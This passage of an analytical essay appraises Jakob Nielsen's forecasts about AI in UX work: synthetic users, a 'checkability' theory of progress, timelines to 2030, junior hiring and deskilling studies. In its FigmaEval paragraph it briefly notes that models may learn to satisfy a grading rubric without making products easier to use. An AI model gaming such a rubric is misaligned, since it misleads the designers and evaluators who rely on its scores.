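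Nielsen's caution about simulated users has more support. In October 2026, Banawa reported in Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* that AI-generated respondents pointed to the same conclusion as a survey of 604 people but gave far fewer distinct answers. This smaller range of answers may be acceptable for choosing between two options, but it is a serious flaw for discovering unusual needs. The same month, Nielsen noted that synthetic users give feedback that is too nice, though he thought they could help designers explore ideas early in a project.

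Deng and colleagues tested a more ambitious version, a "digital twin" of each participant. They gave an AI model the person's interview and other answers, then asked it to predict the person's reactions to real advertisements. On five-point ratings, the twins of people the AI had interviewed were off by about one point on average. Twins given only basic facts such as age, home value and education were almost as accurate. The twins' reasoning was also more analytical than that of the people they imitated, who often reacted by instinct.

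These studies tested whether AI could predict people's opinions. Nielsen's forecast also covered behaviour, which is harder to predict, such as where a hurried customer will misread a form and give up. AI that struggles to predict what a person thinks of an advertisement probably isn't ready to replace a usability test, so "slow" was a sensible prediction for the first year.

### The checkability theory

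Nielsen said his scorecard was right "for the wrong reason". In 2025 he had attributed the ranking to the kind of thinking each task required. His new theory is that AI masters UX tasks in order of how easily someone can verify the results. He argues that AI improves just as fast at work that is hard to verify, but starts later.

There is a good technical reason to expect something like this. AI developers train models by letting them attempt tasks many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed, which is much easier when a computer can do the scoring. When checking is quick, a company can also generate 20 versions and keep the best. Checking a screen against a brief takes moments, but checking a predicted usability problem requires finding people and watching them use the product.

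The theory also helps explain the interview results. Software can easily check whether an interviewer covered every topic in the guide, but it takes an expert to notice that the interviewer missed a promising follow-up question. AI appears to be weaker at spotting such questions.

But the theory undermines the grades, because if AI improves equally fast at all UX work, "slow progress" in simulating users cannot be right. Nielsen's forecasts are valid only as predictions of the order in which AI will become good at each task.

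The two versions predict different dates for harder tasks. In the 2025 version, AI improves at a harder task at a fraction of the speed it improves at an easy one. In the 2026 version, it improves at the same speed but starts some years later. Suppose AI matches an average professional at interviews in year 2 and the best professionals in year 4. If it improves at simulating users a third as fast, it reaches those levels in years 6 and 12. If it instead starts four years later, it reaches them in years 6 and 8. Both versions predict the same skill in year 6, so a single round of studies cannot distinguish them.

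In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. This could mean that AI is improving at different speeds on the two kinds of task. It could also fit a fixed delay, because while progress is accelerating, a task that stays four years behind will fall further behind in score. Distinguishing between these explanations would take the repeated measurements that Nielsen asked for in 2025.

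Some of the apparent pattern may also come from what researchers choose to measure. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) likens predicting job automation from benchmarks to searching under a streetlight. Tasks that are easy to check get benchmarks first, so people hear about AI's success at them first. AI could be equally good at a task that nobody has found a way to score.

Researchers are also making more design work checkable. *FigmaEval* (2026) sets 84 design tasks that require 783 screens, and an AI grades the results with a rubric based partly on Nielsen's usability heuristics. Professional designers also choose between two designs at a time without knowing which AI made them. Benchmarks like this should speed up AI's progress in design, though models may learn to satisfy the rubric without making products easier to use.

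### The timetable to 2030

In his November timetable, Nielsen predicted that AI would draft screens for experts to revise in 2026 and make variations within a company's design system, its library of standard interface parts and rules, in 2027. He expected it to run whole studies in 2028, predict usability problems in 2029 and do all checkable UX work in 2030. The 2026 step has clearly arrived. One of the later dates is much later than he had expected at the start of the year.

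In January 2026, Nielsen wrote that by December AI "should carry out all the steps of the user testing process", although he didn't think it would excel at finding problems. He was extrapolating from work by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take skilled people. That length had reached nearly five hours in late 2025 and was doubling every four months. Three more doublings would bring it to about 39 hours by the end of 2026, roughly the time a quick usability study takes.

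AI then improved faster than this trend. Nielsen (2026) noted in *2026 AI and UX Predictions* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could handle 16-hour tasks by March, while one doubling would have given about 10 hours. In July he still thought AI was likely to handle 39-hour tasks by December. Yet by November he was predicting that AI would take on whole studies in 2028.

The two forecasts may use different standards, since a study can include every step and still be poor. But the predicted date for a concrete UX task moved about two years later while AI in general was ahead of schedule. METR's tasks are mostly software work, where a computer can often check the answer. They appear to be a poor guide to when AI will handle a study that depends on recruiting people, watching them and interpreting what they do. This fits the checkability theory but makes Nielsen's dates for the hardest UX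 work less certain.

### What stays human

Nielsen's list of work that AI won't take over has become shorter. In June 2025 he named agency (starting things unprompted), judgment (choosing among options) and persuasion (winning people over) as lasting human skills.

By May 2026, Nielsen had divided judgment into taste, which means picking the best of several designs, and opinion, which means deciding what deserves the user's time and what the company should refuse to build. In *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping*, he predicted that UX professionals would "shortly stop" doing traditional craft work such as interface design and user research. He expected opinion to stay human, but told designers not to rely on their taste, because much of it consists of matching patterns from earlier work, which AI does well.

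In November, Nielsen predicted that people would be left with two jobs: deciding what is worth doing and aligning the team. The first combines agency with what he called opinion in May, and the second is largely persuasion. So the main task he has stopped reserving for people since 2025 is picking the best option, which is one part of judgment.

Taste is already becoming measurable. *DesignTaste* (2026) compares AI's visual designs with award-winning work, and Kombai's benchmark scores originality automatically. Developers can train models against such scores, so the fact that AI designs look alike today is a weak reason to expect designers to keep this work. In May, Nielsen worried about the opposite problem, that AI would produce many adequate screens that didn't fit together. In both cases, someone has to decide what kind of product the company wants.

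The checkability theory doesn't explain why the last two jobs should stay human. Whether a team adopted a proposal is easy to observe, and whether a product was worth building becomes clearer after it has been on sale for a few years. These checks are slow and noisy, but under Nielsen's theory that only delays AI. In his May article, Nielsen gives a different reason. He says that people have an inherent drive to impose their will on the world, and that colleagues in a meeting will value a human contribution above more accurate data from AI. This reason depends on what people will accept, so humans could keep these jobs even if AI were better at the work.

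The economics paper *What will remain for people to do* argues that some paid work would survive even if AI did every economically useful task more productively than people. People might prefer a human for some tasks and insist on human moral judgment in others. Workers could also keep the tasks where AI's advantage over them is smallest, because AI would be more valuable elsewhere. Deciding what a product should do to its users fits the moral category quite well, but a company might not need many people for it.

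### Superintelligence by 2030

The end of the timetable depends on Nielsen's forecast of superintelligence around 2030, which he defined in January as AI that is better than all living humans at all existing tasks. Taken literally, that includes setting priorities and persuading colleagues, the two jobs he leaves to humans. Those jobs can stay human only if people insist on doing them or can't agree on what doing them better means.

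Some forecasters expect faster progress. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved the group's forecasts earlier. All its forecasters think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happens, Nielsen's dates of 2028 for whole studies and 2029 for predicting usability problems will be too late. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. That is relevant to how soon better models will arrive, but it is little direct evidence about UX.

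Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. There are signs of this in UX. Although AI saved them time, most practitioners in Nielsen Norman Group's 2026 survey, *AI in UX*, felt lukewarm about it, partly because of orders from management to use it. Nielsen reported in May that pay systems, career ladders and hiring criteria had barely adapted to how designers now worked.

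In July, he also described a more specific bottleneck in checking AI's work. AI can produce more whenever a company buys more computing power, but checking the output takes senior staff's attention. An agent that works for 16 hours leaves 16 hours of output that somebody must trust or inspect. Nielsen expected the need for checking to limit adoption well before AI's abilities do, unless better tools make it much faster.

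2030 is a more plausible date for when AI could do this work than for when most companies will let it. A company could have software that runs good usability studies in 2028 and still employ researchers in 2032 because its managers don't trust the results. The delay would be shortest where AI's work is easy to check, so people who produce routine screens are likely to be affected before those who study unfamiliar users.

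## His advice to adopt AI now, and how well it holds up

Nielsen has urged UX professionals to adopt AI since 2023. At first he wanted them to add it to what they already knew, but by 2025 he was telling most of them to abandon the old methods.

### The lesson of the web

Nielsen (2023), in *UX Needs a Sense of Urgency About AI*, based his case for adopting AI now on what happened to UX in the 1990s. In 1994 the web grew from 800 sites to 11,600, while most UX people went on designing PC software. By the time they moved to the web, advertising designers had already settled what a website looked like, mostly without testing anything on users. Nielsen thinks this set web usability back a decade. In June 2023 he saw the same thing happening with AI. Engineers were designing the products, and economists were doing most of the research on how people performed with them. He expected companies to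 buy even clumsy AI tools because they saved so much time. If UX people waited, AI would arrive just as fast and they would have no say in its design.

This part of the argument has held up well, judging by Nielsen's complaint in January 2026 that the AI labs lack UX teams. But the history of the web supports his claim that latecomers would suffer less well. He wrote in the same article that virtually all significant online businesses now employ substantial UX teams. Most people on those teams must have arrived after the pioneers, so the profession's lateness hurt users much more than it hurt UX careers.

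### Five hundred openings for each expert

Nielsen argues for starting early because experienced specialists will be scarce. He imagined commercial websites growing sixfold each year, from 1,000 to 6,000, then 36,000, then 216,000. The third year adds 180,000 sites, and if 10% of them need a UX specialist with two years of web experience, there are 18,000 openings. Two years earlier there were only 1,000 sites, so if 10% of those had a specialist, 100 people qualify, or one for every 180 openings.

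The size of the shortage depends on the growth rate. If demand multiplies by *g* each year and the hiring share stays the same, the number of openings per experienced person is *g*²(*g* − 1). That gives 180 if demand grows sixfold each year and 4 if it doubles. If demand grows 11.6% a year, as Nielsen expects the UX profession to, there would be about seven experienced people for every opening.

For AI, he didn't use the growth model. He guessed that about 2,000 UX professionals were gaining AI experience in 2023 and that at least a million companies would want someone with two years of it in 2025, which works out to 500 openings per professional. He gave no source for either figure.

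His figure of a million is especially hard to believe, because three months later he estimated that just over half a million companies had any UX staff at all. If 1% of those companies had looked for an AI specialist, and 20,000 people had started in 2023, there would be about four candidates for each opening. These guesses are no better founded than his, but they show how easily different assumptions turn the shortage into a surplus.

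Nielsen also expected less experienced people to fill the other 499 vacancies. Companies that hire these people don't have to outbid each other for the pioneers, so the pioneers might not have been able to demand whatever pay they wanted, even in a real shortage.

In January 2026, Nielsen estimated that maybe 20,000 UX professionals, or 1%, understood where AI design was going. The earlier figure of 2,000 was for people getting practical experience in 2023, so the two estimates don't track the same group. A designer could have worked on chatbots for three years without, in Nielsen's view, understanding where AI design was going.

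Nielsen estimated that about 3,000 people in the US were both highly talented and fully committed to AI. He thought it "should not be hard" for a leading lab to fill its team of 100 from that pool. That is 30 candidates for each job, even at the kind of employer that most obviously needs them. He believed that hundreds of thousands of AI products needed better design, but that need creates jobs only when someone budgets for them.

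Some early AI experience also lost its value quickly. In May 2025, Nielsen declared that prompt engineering, the craft of wording instructions to AI, was no longer a viable job. Someone who had spent 2023 and 2024 mastering it had the two years of experience he recommended, but some of it was in a skill he now considered obsolete.

### Abandoning legacy UX

In the 2023 article, Nielsen still allowed for a slow transition. He thought that traditional UX work would pay well for another two or three years and that "solid UX methods will endure". His advice in an interview for UX Design Institute's *AI & UX* was similarly moderate: "Start small, but start now." He expected AI to double a designer's output within about five years, and warned that people who didn't use it would lose their jobs to people who did.

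In *Use the AI Transition Period to Transition Your Career*, Nielsen (2025) gave up this gradual approach and told readers to abandon legacy UX immediately. He compared himself to a great mammoth hunter at the time farming began, and advised young people against becoming his apprentice. He argued that using AI to speed up each step of the old process could double productivity, but that a tenfold gain would require entirely new workflows. He said people would have to invent these because nobody yet knew what they were.

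The best place to do that, in his view, was a company already built around AI. He ranked three kinds of employer:

- An *AI-native* company is a new one that has assumed from the start that AI will be part of everything it does. Nielsen recommended getting a job at one "at almost any cost", though he expected many to go out of business.
- An *AI-first* company is an older one that has made AI its top priority. Inertia and resistance from people who excelled at the old ways hold it back.
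- An *AI-forward* employer, often just one team, pays for experiments with AI and adopts what works, but is happy to keep its old processes in the meantime.

Nielsen also answered a question from the newsletter of ADPList, a mentoring network for designers, about whether to accept half your pay for a job that promises fivefold growth in skills, exposure or future salary within three to five years. He thought people early in their careers should, provided the skills weren't legacy ones.

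A worker who takes half pay for four years loses two years' salary at the old rate. If their pay then rises to five times its old level, they recover the loss in six months. If it rises to 50% above the old level, recovery takes four years, so someone who took the half-pay job in mid-2025 would break even in mid-2033. Nielsen expects superintelligence about three years before that. Giving up pay now for a higher salary in the 2030s is a strange bet for anyone who believes his forecast, unless the job also prepares them for work that doesn't exist yet.

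Nielsen made an exception for people close to retirement, who he said should keep using the methods they know because companies will need them until about 2030. But a company that pays a 62-year-old to run usability tests in 2028 will presumably pay a 30-year-old to do it too. The risk for the younger person comes in the decades after 2030. In May 2026, he warned that those who stick to the old ways "will be unemployable in 5 years".

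### AI in daily UX work

In August 2025, Nielsen accused many designers of being in denial about AI, which is no longer a good description of how they work. In Nielsen Norman Group's 2026 survey of 521 practitioners, more than 99% had generative AI at work, 96% used a general assistant or chatbot, and 66% used at least one agentic tool. The survey also found that AI saves time on nearly every UX task. Using AI is now too common to make an applicant stand out, though refusing to use it may lose them a job.

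Respondents used AI most for desk work, such as writing code and searching existing research, and least for work with users. The most common barriers to adoption were poor output, named by 54%, and data privacy and security, named by 50%. Only 9% reported no barriers.

On average, respondents felt mildly positive about AI at work (3.57 out of 5). Of those who left a comment, 69% said something negative, but people with complaints are more likely to comment, so the average rating is probably the better guide. Most respondents (65%) expected their role to stay important or grow, though researchers and designers felt much less secure than product managers.

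The survey supports Nielsen's advice about choosing an employer. Inventing a workflow takes freedom to experiment, and only 12% of respondents could use virtually any AI tool, while 59% had to choose from an approved list. At startups, 85% of respondents used agentic tools, compared with 42% in government and 36% at nonprofits. These figures can't show whether the people at startups will have better careers.

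AI has also changed what designers spend their time on. In June 2026, Nielsen described a survey by Jaime Rivera and Marianna Russi of the Universidad Nacional de Colombia, which covered 217 designers in 43 countries. Of the designers, 71% spent significantly more time evaluating and filtering AI's output than creating original work. That puts beginners at a disadvantage, because they have had the least practice at telling good work from bad.

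### How a beginner gets experience

In September 2023, Nielsen told newcomers to "gear up for a killer decade in UX". Under his growth forecast, someone who started that year would outrank 7 million newer colleagues by 2035.

Two years later, Nielsen reported job losses among young staff. A Stanford study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. A Harvard study found that companies adopting AI cut junior hiring, relative to other companies, by about 22% of its earlier average. Nielsen concluded that AI had removed about 20% of job opportunities for new graduates. He thought the loss could reach 40% for the class of 2027 and 80% for the class of 2030.

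For his starting figure, Nielsen treats the two studies as measuring the same thing, but Stanford's measures how many young people have jobs and Harvard's how many get hired. Hiring can drop by a fifth while headcount falls much less, because most existing staff stay. Fortune (2025) reported that early-career headcount at AI-adopting companies had fallen 7.7% in six quarters, while senior employment kept growing. For his two later figures, Nielsen simply assumes that the loss will double and then double again. Still, junior UX jobs have moved in the direction he predicts.

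In September 2026, Nielsen reported that employers were asking for more experience and fewer skills. Revelio Labs, a labour data company, had examined 75 million technology job postings. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the average number of skills requested fell 25%, from 28.8 to 21.6, while the experience requested rose 5%, from 4.62 years to 4.85.

The second change is less than three months, and it could happen without any particular job becoming harder to get. Suppose junior postings require one year of experience and all others require an average of 5.5. The overall average would rise by this much if the junior share of postings fell from about 20% to 14%. That is arguably worse for beginners than stricter requirements, because a better application can't get them a job that was never posted.

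Nielsen sees this as more evidence that experience gains value as AI takes over production. He wrote that a course can explain how to run a usability test, but persuading colleagues to act on the findings takes practice with real people. Beginners can't get a job without that practice, which they can only get on the job.

He has admitted that he has no good answer to this. In 2025 he suggested that juniors might have to pay companies for an apprenticeship instead of earning a salary, which would shut out anyone who couldn't afford it. When asked what he would advise a student graduating in 2030, he wrote "I honestly don't know." He thought the best plan would be to leave education and start work at once, but conceded that hardly anyone would hire a high-school dropout for a job worth learning from.

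Building and launching a small product is more realistic. AI makes this much cheaper, and real users will soon expose a bad design. In *Design Hiring Observations*, verifiedinsider (2026) argues that companies should hire juniors now because many already ship code with AI and have no old habits to unlearn. But someone working alone has no colleagues to persuade, and Nielsen expects persuasion to outlast most other skills. Getting noticed is also hard. A recruiter told Dezeen that about 1% of applicants for a job passed initial screening.

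If companies stop training juniors, they will eventually run out of seniors. Nielsen sees this problem but doubts that any company will train people who may leave for a competitor. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on software development, points out that the damage takes years to appear, because a developer who learns too little in 2025 won't be expected to do senior work until 2030–2035. Companies may not need those seniors if Nielsen is right about superintelligence, but they will need them badly if it arrives ten years later than he predicts.

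### Whether relying on AI erodes skill

A beginner who follows Nielsen's advice will use AI from the first day, and may never learn to do the work without it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with logic puzzles in which 124 people put six objects in order using five clues. Participants first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, two of the three groups could buy help, and each request revealed the correct position of one object. Then all participants worked alone again.

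All three groups improved, but the group with cheap help improved least. It gained 1.32 correct placements per minute, compared with 1.66 for the group with expensive help and 1.95 for the group with none, though the difference was only marginally significant. In the final round, the cheap-help group was as accurate as the others but took 21% longer per puzzle than people who had never had help. People who reasoned longer on their own before asking for help gained more skill, but how often they asked made no clear difference.

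In September 2026, Nielsen called this research solid work on the wrong question. He named the design a "confiscation study" because researchers give people a tool, take it away and measure how much worse they perform. He argued that nobody judges carpenters by taking away their hammers, and that schools once worried about pocket calculators, yet no job now depends on adding six-digit numbers by hand. He wanted researchers to measure how well people direct and correct AI while using it.

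Nielsen is right that a test without AI cannot show how well someone works with it. He also doesn't deny that tools erode skills. In an earlier article, he answered "Absolutely" to the question of whether calculators had undermined students' arithmetic, but he claims that the lost skill no longer matters.

That is mostly true for calculators, because their answers are right. AI's answers are often wrong, so its users have to notice mistakes, which may take the skill they never developed. For this reason, Noessel, in *Over-reliance and deskilling*, a talk for designers, considers losing thinking skills more dangerous than earlier kinds of deskilling.

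A trial of software developers comes closer to testing the point. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance, and averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, against 67% for the other group. According to Anthropic, which ran the trial, the gap was largest on debugging questions. Nielsen could fairly call this another confiscation study, since nobody had AI during the quiz. But one of the skills he wants measured is correcting an AI programmer, and a large part of that is finding errors in code.

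How people used AI seemed to matter more than whether they used it. Four participants who delegated everything to it took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the better scorers may have been better programmers.

Larger studies suggest the same thing but do not settle the question. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and concluded that AI harms skill when it replaces practice and may speed up learning when it supports practice. Two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work yet differ greatly in skill. If this is also true of design, employers can no longer learn much about a junior applicant from a polished portfolio and have good reason to ask for experience or a work trial.

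The best evidence for Nielsen's advice comes from people who kept using their AI tools. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 37% described doing work that had previously been beyond them. They also reported learning new skills with AI. These results are self-reported and come from developers who already had jobs. Choudhuri also found that AI supplies skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work.

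Experienced people can lose skill as well. Communications of the ACM describes a study of doctors who routinely used AI during colonoscopies. After they began using it, their detection rate for precancerous lesions in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Nielsen would reply that hospitals should keep using the AI, which is reasonable for routine examinations but leaves open whether these doctors still catch what the AI misses.

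A fair test of Nielsen's position would let all participants keep using the AI, plant errors in its output, and compare how many each group caught. Neither study could do this, because Wu and colleagues used a simulated AI that was never wrong, and Shen and Tamkin didn't let participants use AI on the quiz. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing measurements cannot determine whether AI is eroding skills across the population. None of these studies was about UX.

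### The case for keeping established methods

The evidence strongly supports learning AI tools. They save time, nearly all UX practitioners have them, and a growing share of employers ask for AI skills. The case for dropping established methods depends almost entirely on Nielsen's forecast for 2030.

Employers still ask for traditional UX skills. In the job ads UXmatters analysed, UX designer was still the most common role, and ads for it stressed visual design, prototyping and collaboration. MeasuringU's *What UX Hiring Managers Want and What UX Practitioners Report Doing (2025)* found a close match between the skills managers were looking for and the work practitioners already did. Employers can be slow to notice change, so these findings are better evidence about the next year or two than about 2031.

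A more lasting reason to learn the old methods is that people need them to check AI. In February 2026, Nielsen discussed an AI service from the Baymard Institute, which researches the usability of online shops. The service could apply 209 of the institute's 769 design guidelines with at least 95% accuracy. Nielsen would have accepted 80% so that the AI could cover more guidelines, and relied on people to catch its mistakes. He noted that catching them is quick for a UX expert, while anyone else would be "hard-pressed" to do a good review without AI. At 80% accuracy, somebody would have to recognise and reject 20 of every 100 recommendations. A designer who had abandoned heuristic evaluation in 2025, as Nielsen advised, would be poorly prepared to do that.

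In one passage he said this need would last two years, but in another he said "the next several years." In May 2026 he wrote that designers would need to be better at critique and understand users better. Beginners are unlikely to learn either skill without watching people struggle with a product.

Beginners can reasonably ignore Nielsen's advice to abandon these methods but follow the rest. Planning and running a few usability tests by hand takes weeks, and AI can help with recruiting, transcripts and the report. They lose those weeks if Nielsen's timetable is right, but otherwise the practice helps them tell when an AI's account of a user's problem doesn't match what the user did.
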